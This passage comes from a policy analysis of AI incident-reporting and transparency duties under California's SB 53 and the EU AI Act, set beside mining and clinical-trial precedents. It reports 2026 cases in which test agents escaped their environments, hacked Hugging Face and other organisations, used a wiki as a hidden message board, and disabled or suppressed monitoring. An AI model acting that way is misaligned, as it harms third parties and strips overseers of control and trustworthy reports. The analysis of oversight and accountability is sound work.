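In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act that requires companies registered with the SEC to disclose their American mines' safety records in their annual and quarterly reports, including severe citations for safety violations, proposed fines and deaths. If an inspector finds an imminent danger at a mine, the company must file a separate report within four business days. Foreign companies have to include the records in their annual reports but are exempt from the four-day filing. Unlike most securities disclosure rules, this one applies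 even when the information isn't material to investors.

The mine regulator already published these records on its website, usually within a day of an inspection, so any effect of repeating them in financial reports must come from who saw them and how easily. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, a working paper by Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), compares about 2,700 mines owned by the 151 covered companies with about 23,500 others from 2002 to 2013. It uses a smaller set of mines to count injuries.

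After 2010, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% more at the covered mines than at the others. Injuries that caused at least a week's absence, permanent disability or death fell by 13% more. But coal output per hour worked fell by about 7%, at an estimated cost of about 0.9% of revenue.

Investors appear to be part of the explanation. Before 2010, share prices hardly moved when the regulator posted an order about an imminent danger. Once companies had to file their own reports, their shares fell by an average of 0.7% in the five days after such an order. The fall was largest after a company's first filing, about 2% over two days. Mutual funds, especially those that advertise socially responsible investment, also cut their holdings in companies in the quarters when they made these filings. The share-price results are statistically fairly weak, and three-quarters of the companies never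 had to make such a filing. Annual and quarterly reports may instead have influenced managers directly, because senior executives had to certify their companies' safety records every few months.

This case has little to do with borders, since the mines were all American. It matters for AI because it separates publishing information from getting it in front of people who will act on it. A system card on a developer's website may have about as much effect on investors as the mine regulator's database did. (How much safety information reaches investors in AI companies is a question for their securities filings.)

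The mining records were also easier to check than AI disclosures are. Government inspectors wrote the citations, and the law requires them to visit every underground mine at least four times a year. If a mining company left a citation out of its report, anyone could find it on the regulator's website. Nobody visits AI developers this often, so their disclosures are based mostly on their own tests.

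### Results of clinical trials

Drug companies have always had reason to publish successful trials and leave the others unpublished. A 2007 US law requires a trial's sponsor to post the results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the main data. The sponsor is whoever is responsible for the trial, and can be a company, university, government body or individual doctor from any country. The law covers most trials that have some connection to the United States and test products regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but not the earliest safety trials. Officials did not bring in the detailed rule until 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018.

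DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked every trial on the registry in September 2019 and identified 4,209 with results due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of these trials, and on time or late for 63.8%. The on-time rate had not improved since July 2018. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%.

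After adjusting for differences such as the size of a sponsor's portfolio, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting a trial on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-commercial sponsors. But overdue commercial trials were more likely than overdue non-commercial ones to remain unreported. This would fit companies that have the staff to meet deadlines and miss them partly by choice, although the study can't show motives.

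The regulator's distance may also have mattered. The odds that a sponsor ever reported were less than half as high for trials run entirely outside the United States as for trials run entirely inside it. Trials with sites in both had the highest odds. A sponsor with American sites has more to lose from displeasing the FDA, but it may also be larger or better organised in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

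The law lets the FDA fine a sponsor up to about $10,000 a day. By April 2026 the agency had never collected a fine for missing results, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. That spring it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The agency found that 29.6% of the trials probably covered by the reporting duty had no results posted. DeVito and colleagues put the figure at about 36% in 2019, but the two analyses may have selected trials differently, so sponsors may have improved less than this drop implies.

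Before the FDA can fine a sponsor, it must send a notice of noncompliance and give the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem. By the summer of 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight of these notices since 2021 and listed no fine for any of them. The FDA sent two more in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*), for a total of ten in more than five years.

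At least four of the ten notices went to sponsors outside the United States, so the FDA can reach foreign sponsors. One of the October notices went to Addex, a small Geneva company whose shares trade in Switzerland and on Nasdaq. Addex Therapeutics (2026) reported only CHF 2.2 million in cash at the end of September. A fine of $10,000 a day would use all of it in under nine months, but would be trivial for a large drug company.

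The notices seem to work when the FDA sends them. Acceleron, a biotech company, posted results for an abandoned cancer drug only after the FDA threatened fines, and Ocugen, another biotech company, responded within the 30 days. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, calls the notices highly successful. These sponsors were mostly small, so their response is weaker evidence of how a large company would behave.

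Clinical trials resemble AI safety testing more than the other cases do. The sponsor designs and runs the test itself, knows the result before anyone else and can lose a great deal of money by publishing it. However, a drug company must register its trial at the start, so outsiders can tell that results are due, while AI developers have no such requirement. A registry of planned safety tests would help regulators check whether developers had reported their results, although developers would object that tests change weekly and that some descriptions would be dangerous to publish.

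### Why some duties changed conduct

The four duties differ in who establishes the facts and who acts on them.

| Duty | Who establishes the facts | Who acts on them | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign car recalls | The manufacturer or a foreign government | NHTSA | No measured effect; some large fines under related duties |
| Payments to governments | The company, though host governments have their own records | Activists, journalists and investors | Payments up 12%, investment down 28% |
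| Mine safety | Government inspectors | Investors and senior managers | Injuries down 13%, coal output per hour down 7% |
| Trial results | The sponsor | The FDA, rarely | 41% on time in 2019; about 30% missing in 2026 |

The size of the legal penalty doesn't explain these differences. A year's delay in reporting one trial could cost a sponsor more than $3.6 million, above California's cap for a single violation of SB 53. The mine safety rule carried only the usual penalties for a deficient securities filing.

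The chance of discovery doesn't explain them either. Anyone can see that a trial's results are missing, and DeVito and colleagues set up a public website that tracks each sponsor's overdue trials. In the disclosure inequality, p, the chance of discovery, is close to 1 here, but F, the penalty for silence, is close to zero because the FDA has never collected a fine for missing results.

In the mining and payment cases, F came mainly from people outside the government. Investors could sell a mining company's shares, and activists could embarrass an oil company that paid a poor country too little. About half of the overdue and reported trials that DeVito and colleagues studied had non-industry sponsors, which usually have no shareholders. Even a commercial sponsor may not suffer if it fails to publish trial results for a drug it has stopped developing.

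So a disclosure duty seems to change conduct when readers can link damaging information to a named company and penalize it, or when an official regularly does so for them. Separate government records were a further safeguard for the payment and mining duties. This pattern rests on only four cases, and the payment and mining studies measured what companies did after they had to publish, while DeVito and colleagues measured whether sponsors published at all.

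### Whether selection or other reforms explain the results

The covered companies might have changed even without the disclosure requirement. In the mining study, most of them were listed on a stock exchange, while many of the companies not covered were small private firms. Public anger after Upper Big Branch may have put more pressure on listed companies.

Christensen and colleagues tested this in several ways. Before 2010 the two groups' trends did not differ significantly. Listed and private owners also responded in much the same way to a 2006 safety law that followed an earlier disaster and covered every mine. Listed companies did not start selling their most dangerous mines to private owners more often. Minor citations, which companies don't have to disclose, fell as well, so inspectors were probably not protecting listed companies by recording severe violations as minor ones.

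Some doubt remains because the government put extra pressure on particular mines. After the explosion, the regulator began surprise inspections of mines with poor records. Alpha Natural Resources, which bought the company that owned Upper Big Branch, agreed with federal prosecutors in 2011 to spend at least $80 million on safety. Alpha also made by far the most imminent danger filings of any company in the study. Alpha alone probably can't account for an average across more than 2,000 mines, but prosecution and inspections may explain part of the 13%.

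The rules on payments to governments took effect just as oil prices collapsed, from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. Companies everywhere were cutting investment, and a 28% relative fall in investment is a large effect to attribute to an annual report. Rauter's comparison removes the effect of prices on each industry as a whole, but it would still be misleading if European and Canadian companies were more exposed to the collapse than their rivals.

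To reduce this risk, Rauter also compared companies from the same country whose financial years ended at different times, so that some came under the rules months before others. Investment still fell once the rules applied. It therefore seems fairly certain that the rules reduced investment, but less certain by how much.

Tougher laws against bribery could also have raised payments. Britain's Bribery Act took effect in 2011 and Canada strengthened its law in 2013, both shortly before the reporting rules. But payments by covered and uncovered companies followed similar paths until the reporting duty began, which would be surprising if the bribery laws had already caused a large change.

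Bribery laws also provide evidence about home liability. American prosecutors began to enforce the US ban on bribing foreign officials much more actively in the mid-2000s. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter (2020), in *Reversing the Resource Curse*, found that economic activity within 10 kilometres of African extraction sites then rose by 14%, as measured by night-time light. Light is an indirect measure, and the enforcement punished conduct instead of requiring disclosure. Still, the finding suggests that enforcement at home can change what companies do abroad without relying on readers to react to disclosures.

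The clinical trial record probably understates how well frontier developers would comply, because it covers a different mix of sponsors. Sponsors in the top quarter by number of registered trials had about 17 times the odds of ever reporting compared with those in the bottom quarter. Some of the least experienced sponsors are probably hospitals or single doctors with no one whose job is to know the rules. OpenAI and Google have large legal departments and are more like the biggest drug companies, so they are likely to publish far more than 41% of their required documents on time.

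AI regulators also have fewer companies to monitor. The FDA has to follow up with thousands of trial sponsors, while only a handful of AI developers are large enough to fall under SB 53's strictest requirements. California's attorney general could act on a single missing transparency report.

It is harder to predict from these cases what those documents would contain. DeVito and colleagues checked whether results appeared, not whether they were complete, although they cite earlier research that found registry entries generally good. The cases offer the least guidance on incident reports, which have no set due date like trial results and no inspector's citation like mine safety violations.

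## What OpenAI and Anthropic reported at home and abroad after the 2026 testing incidents

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their models could hack, some of the models broke into other organisations' computer systems. This was the first serious test of incident reporting by AI developers. Both companies are based in San Francisco and sell in Europe, so the incidents raised questions under both California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

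### What came out, and who brought it out

On 16 July, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the model-hosting platform Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent, a model that works through a long task by itself, had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They had left a test environment that the company meant to be isolated and searched for the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability.

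One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol and another was a more capable prototype. In updates on 28 and 29 July, OpenAI said it had never planned to release the prototype and had found a small number of cases in which models had used other people's accounts on public services. Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would independently assess the models' behaviour.

After reviewing its past test runs, Anthropic said on 30 July that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A testing partner's set-up mistake had left Claude connected to the real internet, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). The next day, European Commission officials told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them privately before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI,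 Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Outside researchers revealed the next two cases. Four of them found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. The agents left each other results, links and hints, and some tried to exploit weaknesses in the site. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

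On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The following Wednesday, OpenAI published further cases and announced an internal procedure for reporting such behaviour faster.

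The companies differed in how much they stood to lose by disclosing. By the time OpenAI took responsibility, Hugging Face had made the intrusion public and its security staff had begun to reconstruct what happened, so OpenAI had little to gain by staying silent. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour because it came from the company's own search of its records. But it came nine days after OpenAI's, when an admission would attract less blame than usual, and three days before the EU could start imposing fines.

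OpenAI's July updates mentioned neither the wiki nor RubyGems, although the agents' activity on both had begun in May. OpenAI may not have known about this activity at the time. It later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A duty to report does little if the developer hasn't looked for incidents, and Ramakrishnan argues that fear of liability can discourage developers from doing so.

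### Whether California required a report

The table gives a judgement on each event, since no court or regulator has ruled on any of them.

| Event | Reportable in California? | Reportable in the EU? | What the Commission received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | Doubtful | Probably | A formal report |
| Intrusions at three organisations (Anthropic) | Doubtful | Depends on the harm and the models involved | A private briefing; no public word on a formal report |
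| German wiki (OpenAI) | Probably not | Doubtful | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | Probably not | Doubtful | No formal report by mid-September |
| Agents able to disable monitoring inside OpenAI | Possibly | Probably not | Not known |

Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and none of the published accounts describes one. Based on those accounts, the incidents could qualify only under the fourth category, which covers a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception.

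The Hugging Face intrusion arguably fits the fourth category, because the models got around OpenAI's controls during a test designed to measure hacking, not disobedience. But breaking out of an environment doesn't necessarily involve deceiving anyone. OpenAI could also argue that the models carried out the advanced attacks it had asked for, only against the wrong target, and that their behaviour didn't show the materially increased catastrophic risk the law requires. A lawyer advising OpenAI in July could reasonably have reached either conclusion.

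The incident in the last row of the table is a closer fit, although it attracted much less attention. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The agents were doing ordinary work, so the exception for tests wouldn't help the company. If they acted to hide something from OpenAI, the only remaining question would be catastrophic risk.

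California, the companies' home state, keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed one. In Brussels, journalists could ask a spokesperson whether a report had arrived and publish the answer. The public therefore learned more about compliance with the EU's reporting rule than with California's, even though both systems keep the reports secret.

Congress may repeat California's exception for tests. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. Their bill would require reports of a loss of control, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). It therefore probably would not have required a report of the intrusion. According to DeepLearning.AI, the draft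 predates Hugging Face's disclosure by three days, which may explain the mismatch.

Lawmakers have a good reason to exempt tests. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in them, and a duty to report every instance would swamp officials and discourage testing. A narrower exemption that ended when a model reached someone else's system could keep most of that benefit. OpenAI has called for a stronger SB 53. The call may be sincere, and a stronger law would also suit OpenAI, which already publishes its incidents, because rivals would have to do the same.

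### Whether the EU required a report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report but might not require one for future incidents. Much depends on whether a break-in at a company's database, like a theft of model weights, counts as serious harm to property.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that the Code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches makes the duty clearer for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the Code.

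The harder question is whether the Act applied at all. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that nothing a model does during a pre-release test can breach the Act. A Commission official told journalists that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

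The lawyers' reading is more literal. Article 2 exempts an activity, and an unplanned escape is arguably part of that activity. The article excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, which seems to help the Commission, but the Act defines such testing as something a company sets up on purpose to gather data. OpenAI had tried to keep its test out of real-world conditions.

The Commission has better arguments that don't depend on the escape, including one about GPT-5.6 Sol. Only one of the two models in the test was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If Sol was already on the market when the test ran, an exemption for work before release shouldn't cover it. OpenAI might answer that it had weakened Sol's refusals for the test, so the model that escaped wasn't the one customers were using.

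Article 55 also supports covering work done before release, because it requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from developing as well as selling them. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It could then act against the companies without proving that they had missed a reporting deadline. The argument is weakest for a prototype that never reaches customers, because Article 55 applies to providers that place models on the EU market.

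If the lawyers are right, a developer could have to report to the EU when its released chatbot causes a death but not when its most dangerous unreleased model attacks a hospital. If the Commission is right, any test that accidentally affects the outside world could lead to a fine, and some developers might test less. The Commission's reading seems the better policy, since a company can avoid fines by containing its tests. But the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question, and OpenAI has a respectable defence based on the text.

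On 7 September, while answering questions about the wiki incident, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he declined to say when it had arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Both accounts could be true if Regnier meant the earlier report about Hugging Face, but the published statements don't make clear which report he meant.

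The Commission was clearer about RubyGems, saying it knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv presented this as a breach of EU rules but noted that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be to require a report. Even if the researchers are right that agents tried to exploit a flaw, an attempt that harmed nobody would be hard to fit within the Act's definition of a serious incident. Euractiv's more cautious suggestion that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly seems fair.

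### The AI Office's first requests

Until August the AI Office had little power to insist on answers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement began on 2 August. The Office can now demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can also ask for source code.

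By 1 September the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. Most of the requests seem to have concerned copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that only selected developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, didn't name these developers, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

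After the incidents, the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts, held a special meeting on 9 October on models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the European Commission. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing the Euronews report, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) states that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

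The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

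The requests make the research exemption less important in practice, because a company that believes the Act doesn't cover its tests can still face a penalty for misleading the AI Office about them. Either company could refuse to answer on principle, but that would start a public fight with a regulator in a market both want to keep.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents. The allegations in the 31-page complaint, as AFP describes it, have not been tested in court. Bonta alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). He also alleges that in June OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites.

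The state makes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, so this is largely disclosure liability. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people.

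The nuisance claim looks more novel. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. That paint was already on people's walls, whereas Bonta is relying mostly on what OpenAI's agents might do next. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI will presumably answer that tests that find dangers have considerable social value.

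Neither claim rests on a failure to report under SB 53. That fits the analysis above, although the state could still use breaches of other laws to show that a business practice was unlawful. The suit therefore suggests that California's older, general laws currently apply more broadly to AI testing than SB 53 does, even though the legislature wrote SB 53 for that purpose.

Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The named defendants are OpenAI's for-profit company and the nonprofit foundation that controls it. If each of 80 episodes counted as one violation by both, the total would be

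80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That would be trivial for OpenAI, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted individual communications as separate violations. If a court did the same for each misleading safety statement that a Californian received, OpenAI could owe much more.

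The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is seeking court orders that would require the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order would probably matter more than the penalties, since a judge in San Francisco could supervise it and punish the company for ignoring it.

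OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The figure doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's July update, in which the company said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK adds that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that some may have been minor.

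The attorney general is still not satisfied. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, in September according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) or in October according to IBTimes UK. The office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions and accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

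Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own publications as evidence. It cites the October report about agents disabling their monitoring and a November research report that more capable models are harder to supervise, and contrasts them with the company's assurances that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight. The worry that disclosures become evidence for claimants at home now has a real example. But the admissions are damaging mainly because OpenAI had given those assurances, so a developer could respond by promising less instead of admitting less. OpenAI published both reports after the Hugging Face incident, when investigations were under way or clearly in prospect, so any chilling effect was not yet strong enough to stop it from publishing them.

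OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new reporting procedure, and said that the company would keep working with the attorney general. His complaint has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, and the suit names neither. If the developer that discloses most is the only one sued, others may become less willing to disclose. California can reply that OpenAI's agents caused the worst known incident, and that the company published much of this information only after outsiders had found some of it.

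### Pressure from home and from abroad

Other states acted before California. In August Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. That month the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) subpoenaed the company's records under the state's deceptive trade practices law. Florida's attorney general later asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws.

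Host jurisdictions supplied much of the early pressure, and they could do so under consumer laws that are not specific to AI. California added the figure of more than 80 episodes and a realistic prospect that OpenAI would be ordered to change how it tests. It isn't clear that this information came out only because California is OpenAI's home, since Alabama and the Commission may have received similar answers and kept them confidential.

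The July disclosures are hard to attribute to either kind of law. SB 53 probably didn't require them, and the AI Office couldn't yet impose fines, though both companies knew it soon could. Customers, the victims' investigations and a wish to be seen as responsible could explain much of what the companies did. The timing fits some influence from the EU's approaching powers, but a developer with no European business might have disclosed the same things in the same week.

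Home liability can't explain the differences between OpenAI and Anthropic either, because they share a home jurisdiction. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced an offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. By October the AI Office had found both companies' voluntary documents insufficient. The comparison suggests that a company's own choices matter a good deal when a host jurisdiction can only request cooperation, and somewhat less once it can require it.

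A company's national government can also weaken the pressure a host jurisdiction puts on it. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could worsen the dispute. If Washington threatened retaliation, the Commission might settle for less than the Act allows. California's attorney general doesn't face that obstacle in a California court, but a federal law overriding state AI rules could create another.

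Two companies over one summer are too few to separate these influences. Both are American, both had signed the Code, and both were under intense public attention. Neither is based in a country where foreign claimants would struggle to collect damages or obtain records. A Chinese developer whose model did the same thing would be a much better test of whether home liability matters, but only if someone outside the company found out.

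## Comparing what American, European and Chinese developers publish

Few testing incidents become public, but every developer decides what to publish when it releases a model. Comparing those publications is a weaker test of how home liability affects disclosure than comparing companies' responses to a break-in, but it covers more companies and countries.

### How to test for an effect of home law

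If American developers publish more than Chinese ones, American law might be the reason, but so might American customers or investors. A change in one place's law gives a better test. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so one can compare how much disclosure changed at developers based in California with how much it changed elsewhere. The estimated effect of the law is

(C₁ − C₀) − (E₁ − E₀)

where C is the average disclosure score of developers based in California, E is the average for developers based elsewhere, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the law. Subtracting the change in E removes anything that affected everyone, such as stricter grading. Rauter's study of oil and mining payments used the same idea.

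The estimate is misleading if the two groups would have diverged without the law, or if the score measures something the law doesn't require. The method also needs a comparison group unaffected by the law. Foreign developers nearly meet that condition, because California would struggle to enforce SB 53 abroad and some of them, such as Mistral, probably fall below its computing threshold.

This method can't isolate the effect of the EU's rules on European developers, because those rules apply equally to American developers. Since most documents required by the EU and China go to officials rather than the public, a Chinese or European developer could obey every rule at home and still publish very little.

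### General transparency before SB 53

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gives the best picture of disclosure just before SB 53 took effect. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover how a company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it after release. They asked each company for a report on these points, and seven sent one. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

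| Home | Companies and scores out of 100 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 36 |
| Other US states | IBM 95, Amazon 39 | 67 |
| Israel | AI21 Labs 66 | 66 |
| China | DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26 | 29 |
| France | Mistral 18 | 18 |

The nine American companies averaged 43 and the other four averaged 36. Most of the gap concerned what happens after release, such as usage data and ways to hold the company accountable, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

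The American lead depends on IBM and Writer, which sell AI to businesses. Without them, the American average falls to 31. The seven companies based in California, which SB 53 binds most tightly, averaged about the same as the four foreign ones. So Californian companies in general were no more transparent than foreign ones before the law took effect.

Whether a company submitted its own report predicted its score better than its home country did. The seven that submitted one averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral were in the lower group, but so were the American companies Anthropic, Midjourney and xAI. Part of the gap may arise because companies with more to disclose are more willing to take part, and part because the researchers couldn't find everything the other companies had published.

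Mistral's score fell by 37 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, more than any other company's. Mistral had written its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and the researchers had also made several indicators harder to meet. It scored zero on how it acquired its training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the researchers scored a model that Mistral released in May 2025, before the requirement took effect. The next edition could show whether the requirement changed what Mistral publishes.

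The Transparency Index is only partly about safety. A company can score well by documenting its data and computing power, even if its tests for dangerous abilities are limited.

### Safety grades in 2026

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on safety in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The evidence was mostly public documents, along with survey answers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The overall score is the average of the six grades, where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

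| Company | Home | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Published framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | California | 2.66 | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | California | 2.28 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | California, through its parent | 2.01 | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | California | 1.32 | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | D | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | D | No |
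| xAI | California | 0.65 | D | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | D- | No |

All five American companies have published a framework, and none of the other four has. If the five frameworks were distributed at random among the nine companies, this split would occur one time in 126, so it is probably not a coincidence. But California's SB 53 can't be the original cause, because all five had published a framework before the law took effect. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Some companies outside the United States had also published frameworks before California passed SB 53, including Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada.

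Seven of the nine companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework. The five American companies among them eventually did, while Mistral and Z.ai still had not two years later. This is evidence of a difference between the American companies and the other two, but no law in their home jurisdictions required a framework when they made the promise.

Companies based in the same country also differ widely. Anthropic and xAI, both American, are 2 points apart, about twice the gap between the American average of 1.8 and the Chinese average of 0.7. xAI scored below two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba.

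The scores measure more than disclosure. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether it signed the EU's Code. Reviewers could weigh the indicators in each area as they liked, and the Institute says it couldn't independently verify companies' claims.

### Before and after 1 January 2026

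Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) provides a rough "before" measurement. It came out in December 2025 and covered the same companies except Mistral. The areas for safety frameworks and information sharing had the same number of indicators in both editions. Converting each letter grade to its number gives these averages:

| Area | Group | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
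| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety frameworks | Five Californian companies | 1.90 | 1.94 | +0.04 |
| Safety frameworks | Three Chinese companies | 0.23 | 0.47 | +0.23 |
| Information sharing | Five Californian companies | 2.28 | 2.20 | −0.08 |
| Information sharing | Three Chinese companies | 1.57 | 0.90 | −0.67 |

The estimated effect of SB 53 is about −0.2 (0.04 − 0.23) for safety frameworks and about +0.6 (−0.08 + 0.67) for information sharing. The latter is more than half a letter grade.

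The result for frameworks should count for more because SB 53 regulates them directly, and that result shows no sign that the law helped. Among the Californian companies, Anthropic and Meta improved, Google DeepMind and xAI got worse, and OpenAI stayed the same. The small Chinese gain came from Alibaba, whose grade rose from F to D-. Alibaba still had no framework, but the reviewers gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team.

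The positive result for information sharing is hard to attribute to SB 53. Most of the ten indicators concern things the law doesn't mention, such as publishing the instructions a company gives its chatbot or answering the Institute's survey. Only the indicator on reporting serious incidents comes close to a duty in the law. The Chinese companies' grades may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to SB 53, and a new reviewer joined the panel between editions, which could have affected the grades.

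Companies may also have changed before the winter edition, since California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. If some prepared early, the "before" figures would already include part of the law's effect, and the estimate would be too small. That December, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its older voluntary policy. The Future of Life Institute reported that all five American companies published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, which makes the two laws' effects difficult to separate.

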